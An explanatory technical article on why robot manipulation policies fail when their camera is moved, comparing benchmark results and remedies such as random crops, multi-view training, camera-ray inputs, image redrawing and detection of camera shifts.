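An agent that clicks on a screen acts on the same image it sees, so when its target shifts in the image, the click only has to shift with it. A robot arm moves in a room, and the camera's position determines where objects in that room appear in the image. If a bowl appears slightly further right than before, the bowl may have moved, and the gripper must then go further right. But someone may instead have bumped the camera, and then the gripper must go to the same place as before.

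### The bowl or the camera

Suppose a camera looks straight at a table from a distance Z. If the bowl's sideways position is X and the camera's is C, the bowl appears this many pixels from the center of the image:

u = f × (X − C) / Z

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, about 270 for an image 224 pixels wide that covers 45 degrees. If the bowl is one meter from the camera, moving it 4 cm to the right changes u by 11 pixels, and so does moving the camera 4 cm to the left. Turning the camera by a little over two degrees has nearly the same effect.

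A shift-tolerant encoder cannot distinguish these cases. A shift-invariant encoder discards the 11-pixel shift, and a shift-equivariant one keeps it but doesn't identify its cause. The redesigned encoders described earlier would make the measurement of the shift steadier, but they wouldn't identify its cause either.

If the gripper is in view at sideways position G and at about the same distance as the bowl, it appears at f × (G − C) / Z. Subtracting this from the bowl's position in the image gives f × (X − G) / Z, which doesn't depend on the camera's position. So a policy (a model that chooses the robot's movements) could steer by the gap between gripper and bowl even if the camera has moved. This works best if the policy outputs relative movements, such as "2 cm to the right". A policy that outputs absolute positions also needs the camera's position.

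In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested a policy on six simulated tasks filmed from many directions. It did worse on all six when they varied the robot's position on the table and the table's position on the floor. They conclude that such policies infer the camera's position from the fixed background, a shortcut that fails when the robot or table moves.

Another shortcut is to memorize where the object usually is. A policy that always reaches for the same spot is unaffected by a moved camera but fails when the object moves. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this shortcut in LIBERO, a widely used set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks. Several policies coped well when extra objects cluttered the table but failed far more often when the target was in a new place. When the instruction named a different object from the usual one,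 success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the old object.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, tested both cases. They ran pairs of simulated attempts that were identical until the gripper came near the object. Then one attempt continued as before, while in the other the camera shifted, the target moved, or one of six other changes occurred. The arm should carry on after a camera shift, perhaps with a correction, but plan a new reach if the target has moved. The table shows the change in success rate for six of the 14 policies, with 1,000 pairs for each kind of change.

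| Policy | Camera shifted | Target moved |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | −55.9 points | −52.3 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | −35.6 | −42.1 |
| π0.5 | −23.9 | −34.6 |
| MolmoAct2 | −17.9 | −32.0 |
| Light-WAM | −3.0 | −40.7 |
| HiMem-WAM | +0.9 | −43.7 |

All but one of the 14 policies lost more when the target moved, partly because a target that moves in mid-reach makes the task itself harder. Still, HiMem-WAM's result shows that tolerating a moved camera and following a moved object are separate abilities. HiMem-WAM may steer by the gap between gripper and object and react too slowly, or it may make little use of the outside camera. The success rates fit either explanation.

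### Cameras moved a long way

Fei and colleagues made 2,000 variants of the LIBERO tasks for each of seven kinds of change. The camera variants altered only the third-person camera, which stands outside and films the whole scene. Many arms also carry a wrist camera near the gripper, and that one stayed as it was. The variants moved the outside camera in three ways:

- further from the scene, to between 1.01 and 2.00 times the original distance
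- around the scene, by 15 to 75 degrees
- turned on the spot, by 2 to 10 degrees

| Policy | Original camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% |

The paper's summary calls these changes modest, which fits a two-degree turn but not a camera that has moved 75 degrees around the table or doubled its distance, where the image looks very different. The results table averages over all of these changes, so it can't show how far a camera must move before a policy starts to fail. The benchmark sorts its tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four policies solved each one, not by the size of the change.

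The clearest evidence that a wrist camera helps comes from OpenVLA-OFT, which lost 37.4 points with one and 78.5 without one when the outside camera moved. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its view of the bowl during the last few centimeters is the same wherever the outside camera stands. In another test, Fei and colleagues replaced the outside camera's picture with a black image, and three policies still completed 43 to 67 percent of their tasks.

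A wrist view doesn't guarantee that a model will cope with a moved camera, though. π0 also takes several camera images and still lost more than 78 points. π0-FAST kept most of its successes, even though it starts from the same pretrained VLM as π0 and differs mainly in how it produces movements. If the image encoder alone caused the failures, we would expect both models to lose about the same amount. This evidence is only suggestive, because training may have changed their encoders in different ways.

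### Smaller moves

The experiments with smaller changes show that some policies perform worse even when the camera has moved only a little. Zhang and colleagues repeated the camera shift with X-VLA, reducing each task's change in camera position, angle and field of view to 25 or 50 percent of its original size. They also compared a camera that had moved before the task started with one that moved as the gripper neared the object.

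| Strength of the camera change | Moved before the start | Moved during the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| 25% | 36.0% | 51.7% |
| 50% | 7.0% | 29.1% |
| 100% | 1.3% | 12.4% |

X-VLA's success rate without any shift is only 68.2 percent because the tasks come from harder variants of LIBERO. When the camera had moved before the task started, a quarter of the full change halved that rate. The full change had less effect on two other policies. When present from the start, it lowered π0.5's success rate from 79.5 to 51.3 percent and HiMem-WAM's from 72.5 to 68.8 percent.

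After a large camera move, X-VLA often failed to get near the object, while after a small one it more often got close but failed to finish the task. When the camera had moved by the full amount before the start, the gripper never came within 18 cm of the object in 516 of 1,000 attempts. At quarter strength this happened in only 119, but in another 521 the gripper got that close and the task still failed. An aiming error of a few centimeters would produce the pattern seen at quarter strength, although Zhang and colleagues did not measure where the gripper closed.

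HiMem-WAM's success rate barely changed when the full shift came during the task (72.6 percent, against 72.5 percent without a shift). But 66 tasks went from success to failure and 67 from failure to success, so 13.3 percent of tasks changed outcome. Without a repeat of the unshifted run, it is unclear how many would have changed anyway.

In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) turned one camera at a time by a known angle. Each number below is how many of 120 simulated attempts succeeded.

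| Change | X-VLA | π0.5 | τ0-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 108 | 116 |
| Wrist camera turned 5° | not given | 83 | not given |
| Wrist camera turned 10° | 113 | 63 | 114 |
| Wrist camera turned 20° | not given | 23 | not given |
| Outside camera turned 2° | 101 | not tested | not tested |
| Outside camera turned 10° | 10 | not tested | not tested |
| Outside camera moved 10 cm | 56 | not tested | not tested |

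Turning the wrist camera by ten degrees reduced π0.5's successes by about 40 percent but barely affected X-VLA and τ0-VLA. X-VLA depends on the outside camera instead, and turning that camera by only two degrees led to 15 fewer successes, a drop unlikely to be chance. X-VLA outputs absolute positions, whereas π0.5 and τ0-VLA output relative movements. X-VLA's dependence on the outside camera therefore fits the argument about the gap between gripper and bowl, though these policies differ in many other ways.

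The figures for π0.5 may overstate its sensitivity. Policies usually plan a series of movements at once, called a chunk, and carry out some of it before using a new camera image. π0.5 made 50 movements between images in the setting that gave 108 successes. With ten movements between images, it had 114 successes and also did much better when Hwang and colleagues distorted its movements, so it may do better with a turned camera too. But using new images more often does not solve the problem for every policy. Zhang and colleagues separately varied the interval between images for four policies. At every interval, success was 11 to 23 points lower after a change than without one, and X-VLA did worst at the shortest interval.

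Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, shifted the camera image in software by a random amount of up to 15 percent of its height and width, without moving the simulated camera. π0's success rate fell from 96.0 to 74.6 percent. In an image 224 pixels wide, the largest sideways shift is 34 pixels, which is what turning the camera from the earlier example by about seven degrees would produce.

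Shifting an image in software resembles turning the camera slightly, but not moving it sideways. When a camera moves 5 cm to the side, an object one meter away shifts by about 14 pixels in the image and one at 1.5 meters by about 9, so no single shift of the whole image can reproduce the change.

None of these studies searched for the most damaging camera position. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' main test, which used two fixed versions of every change. π0.5's success rate differed by 35.6 points between the two versions of the camera shift. Each version used different tasks, so the difference can't be attributed to the camera alone, but someone who can move the camera and try several positions would probably do more harm than these averages suggest.

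### Shifts of a few pixels

Most of the evidence in earlier cases came from shifts of one to 28 pixels, but none of these robot studies gives a separate success rate for shifts of one to five pixels. The two-degree turn that left X-VLA with 15 fewer successes moves the image by about nine pixels with the example camera.

Some of their data must include shifts this small. The smallest change in Fei and colleagues' range moves the camera to 1.01 times its original distance, which shifts a point 100 pixels from the image center by one pixel. Their camera result combines attempts at that distance with attempts at twice the distance. In Guo and colleagues' test, only about one random shift in 100 would be three pixels or less both horizontally and vertically.

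It is therefore unknown whether patch-grid phase matters to a robot arm. The effect may be smaller than in the image classifiers, because three pixels at one meter correspond to 11 mm, which many grasps can tolerate, and the arm gets new pictures as it approaches. But policies make hundreds of decisions in a row, and a small early difference can grow.

An experiment in simulation could easily test whether an aiming error or the patch grid is responsible. It would turn the outside camera in steps of 0.2 degrees, which move the image by about one pixel each, up to three degrees, which moves it by a whole 14-pixel patch. An aiming error should make success fall steadily with the angle. If the patch grid were responsible, success should fall and then partly recover near three degrees, where the image lines up with the grid again, as it did for the adversarial images.

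### What each remedy requires

Researchers have tried changing the training, the input or the image itself so that policies still work after the camera moves. These methods differ most in what they require after the move.

| Remedy | Before deployment | Each time the camera moves |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | a small change to the training program | nothing |
| Demonstrations from many viewpoints | thousands of extra recordings, usually simulated | nothing |
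| Training for equal actions | further training on altered images | nothing |
| Camera position as an input | a retrained policy, and known camera positions for all training data | a new calibration |
| Redrawing the image | software that reconstructs the original view | a new calibration, and usually depth information |
| One-shot adaptation | a way to adjust part of the policy | one new demonstration |

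### Random crops

The easiest way to prepare a policy for a moved camera is to crop every training image at a slightly different position while keeping the recorded robot movement the same. If the crop keeps 90 percent of the width and height of a 224-pixel image, or 202 pixels, it can sit at 23 positions across and 23 down, so the policy sees each scene shifted by up to 11 pixels from the center in each direction. This trains the policy to treat every shift as camera movement, which is safe as long as the image also shows the gripper or something else that marks the robot's position.

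The software then enlarges the window back to 224 pixels, which makes everything in the training images 11 percent bigger. If the robot later receives the full image, every object looks smaller than it did in training, and a cup that should appear 89 pixels from the center appears at 80. The deployed robot's images must therefore be cropped to the central 202-pixel window and enlarged in the same way. If a laboratory downloads a policy and omits this step, it introduces a camera error even though the camera has not moved. Hwang and colleagues varied eight evaluation settings for X-VLA and π0.5, including the central crop, and the number of movements the robot makes before looking again had the largest effect.

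Random crops raised success on all three tasks where Jiang and colleagues compared training with and without them. They suggest that each crop works like an additional virtual camera. But crops cover only a narrow range of camera angles. Shifts of 11 pixels correspond to turns of a little over two degrees, so crops alone can't prepare a policy for the camera moves in the larger tests.

### Showing the policy other viewpoints

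Fei and colleagues addressed larger camera moves with more training data. They replayed LIBERO's recorded movements in altered simulations, some with the camera in a new place, and kept only the attempts that still succeeded. The resulting set of more than 20,000 demonstrations pairs the same movements with many different pictures. Further training on this set raised the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 55.6 to 92.8 percent on tasks with a moved camera.

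This is the largest gain in any of these studies, but the training cameras differed from the test cameras by only five degrees around the scene. The result shows that a policy can fill small gaps between viewpoints it has seen, but it is weak evidence about cameras outside that range. The training also helped little when the arm started in a different pose, raising success only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent.

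Guo and colleagues built the idea of equal actions into the training goal. Their method, RobustVLA, alters the image and penalizes the policy if the movement it then predicts differs from the demonstrated one. Because there are many ways to alter an image, the program has to choose one at each step. It picks the alteration i with the highest score

score(i) = harm(i) + α × √(log n / nᵢ)

where harm(i) is how much the alteration has recently raised the policy's error, n is the number of steps so far, nᵢ is how often the program has already used alteration i, and α sets how much weight the second term gets. That term makes the program return now and then to alterations it has neglected. The method also trains the policy against small errors in its own movements.

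| Version of π0 | Unaltered images | Images shifted by up to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.0% | 74.6% |
| Trained on randomly chosen alterations | 94.8% | 72.3% |
| RobustVLA with random choice instead of the score | 94.9% | 62.3% |
| RobustVLA | 95.5% | 92.7% |

Training on random alterations did not help against shifts, and the full method without its scoring rule did worse than no special training. The choice of alterations evidently matters a great deal, so adding a few shifted images may not fix the problem. The gain also depends on the model. On OpenVLA, the same method raised success under shifts only from 42.9 to 47.3 percent.

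Guo and colleagues justify the equal-action goal by noting that shifting the image doesn't change the robot's physical situation, so the best movement stays the same. This reasoning fails when the robot itself moves. If someone pushes the arm's base sideways along the table while the camera stays put, the right movements change even though much of the background looks the same. A policy trained very hard to ignore shifts might also ignore some that matter, which the experiments do not test. In their trials on a real arm, Guo and colleagues again altered the images in software instead of moving a camera.

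### Telling the policy where the camera is

If the camera's position decides what a shift means, the direct solution is to supply it. Jiang and colleagues give the policy six additional numbers for every pixel. They describe the line that runs from the camera through that pixel into the room:

- d, the direction of the line (three numbers)
- m = p × d, where p is any point on the line, such as the camera's own position (three numbers)

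The symbol × stands for the cross product of two vectors. The vectors d and m fix one line in space, called a Plücker ray, and m is the same whichever point on the line is used as p. Coordinates refer to a fixed frame in the room. When the camera turns, a stationary bowl appears at different pixels, but those pixels now carry almost the same ray as the old ones did. When the bowl moves, it appears on a different ray, so the policy can distinguish the two cases.

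Giving the policy a map of rays also resolves the problem with random crops, which otherwise teach it to ignore shifts. Jiang and colleagues crop the image and the map together, so every pixel keeps its own ray and the policy still has correct information about what the crop shows.

The study tested three kinds of policy without wrist cameras on six simulated tasks, with cameras spread over a half circle around the scene. The table gives the average success rate over the six tasks.

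| Policy | Without the rays | With the rays |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 25.4% | 35.3% |
| Diffusion Policy | 17.3% | 27.9% |
| SmolVLA | 31.3% | 43.1% |

Success rose for every policy on every task, by 0.4 to 34.8 points, but the policies still failed most of the time. These tests were harder than the LIBERO ones because the policies had to handle a wide range of cameras with no close-up view, and the gains aren't directly comparable with those of Fei and colleagues.

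Giving a policy the camera's position also reduces the training data it needs. A policy without the rays needed several times as many training cameras to match one that received them. Giving each pixel its own ray helped, but compressing the camera's position into a single token gave no visible benefit. Of the four kinds of output that Jiang and colleagues compared, relative movements of the gripper worked best, as expected from the argument about the gap, and the rays helped with all four.

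They also used a real arm and moved real cameras, which the other studies did not. They recorded 200 demonstrations for each of three tasks, such as hanging a mug, and covered the background with green cloth to remove visual cues. The rays improved both policies they tested on every task, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 21 attempts per setting.

Someone has to measure where the camera is, and by the earlier formula a two-degree error misplaces a bowl one meter away by 3.5 cm. Jiang and colleagues warn that errors in the measured position could add to errors in control. On the real arm, they measured the positions with printed markers and the rays still helped, but they did not test how large an error the policies tolerate.

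### Correcting the picture or the movement

Software can redraw each image as the original camera would have seen it, which leaves the policy unchanged. This is easier if the camera only turned, because every line of sight still passes through the same point. The software can then compute where each pixel belongs without knowing how far away anything is, and only a strip at the edge is missing. If the camera moved sideways, near objects shift more than distant ones, so the software needs the depth of the scene and has to invent whatever the new camera can't see.

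Hwang and colleagues provide some evidence from a related problem that redrawing the image can work. They changed the appearance of a simulated arm's gripper but not its mechanics, so only the wrist camera's picture differed. X-VLA and π0.5 then each failed all 100 attempts. When software painted the familiar gripper back into the picture, X-VLA succeeded 92 times and π0.5 76 times, so the unfamiliar picture had caused most of the failures. But the software used exact depth and outlines from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate.

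One-shot adaptation leaves the new camera image unchanged and adjusts part of the policy, using a single demonstration recorded with the camera in its new position. It needs no calibration or depth data, but a person has to guide the arm through the task again each time the camera moves. It therefore suits a camera that has been permanently remounted better than one that sags a little every week.

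The link between picture and movement can also break on the robot's side. Hwang and colleagues turned the frame of reference in which the arm carries out its commands by 15 degrees, so that "forward" pointed somewhere else. Successes fell from 108 of 120 to 25 for π0.5 and from 96 to 18 for OpenVLA. To repair this, they made six small test movements and fitted a matrix M that describes how the arm responds to commands. If M₀ is the matrix for the original robot, the software multiplies each command by

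C = M⁻¹M₀

and the arm then moves as the original one would have. This raised π0.5 to 110 successes and OpenVLA to 87, without any training. X-VLA needed no correction, because its absolute positions already refer to the room. The test movements never involve the camera, so they can't reveal that the camera has moved.

### Noticing the move

Calibration, redrawing and one-shot adaptation all assume that somebody knows the camera has moved. Hwang and colleagues tried to detect changes from the first image of a task, before the arm does anything. They pass images from the old and new setups through the policy's own encoder, average the visual tokens of each image into one vector, and compute

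distance = average of [1 − cos(new vector, old vector)]

over 20 matched starting scenes. For the wrist camera, setups with a larger distance tended to have lower success, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.76 for the four policies that use one. For the outside camera, the correlation was −0.38 for X-VLA and close to zero for the other three. X-VLA was the policy that a two-degree turn of the outside camera had hurt, so the measure is weak just where a warning would be most useful.

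The averaging may be part of the reason. When an image shifts by a few pixels, most of its content is still there, so the average over all tokens hardly changes. But the arm misses the bowl because the positions of things in the image have changed. A printed marker on the table, like the ones Jiang and colleagues used to measure their camera positions, would be a more direct check. Software can compute the camera's position from the marker before each task and stop the arm if the camera has moved.
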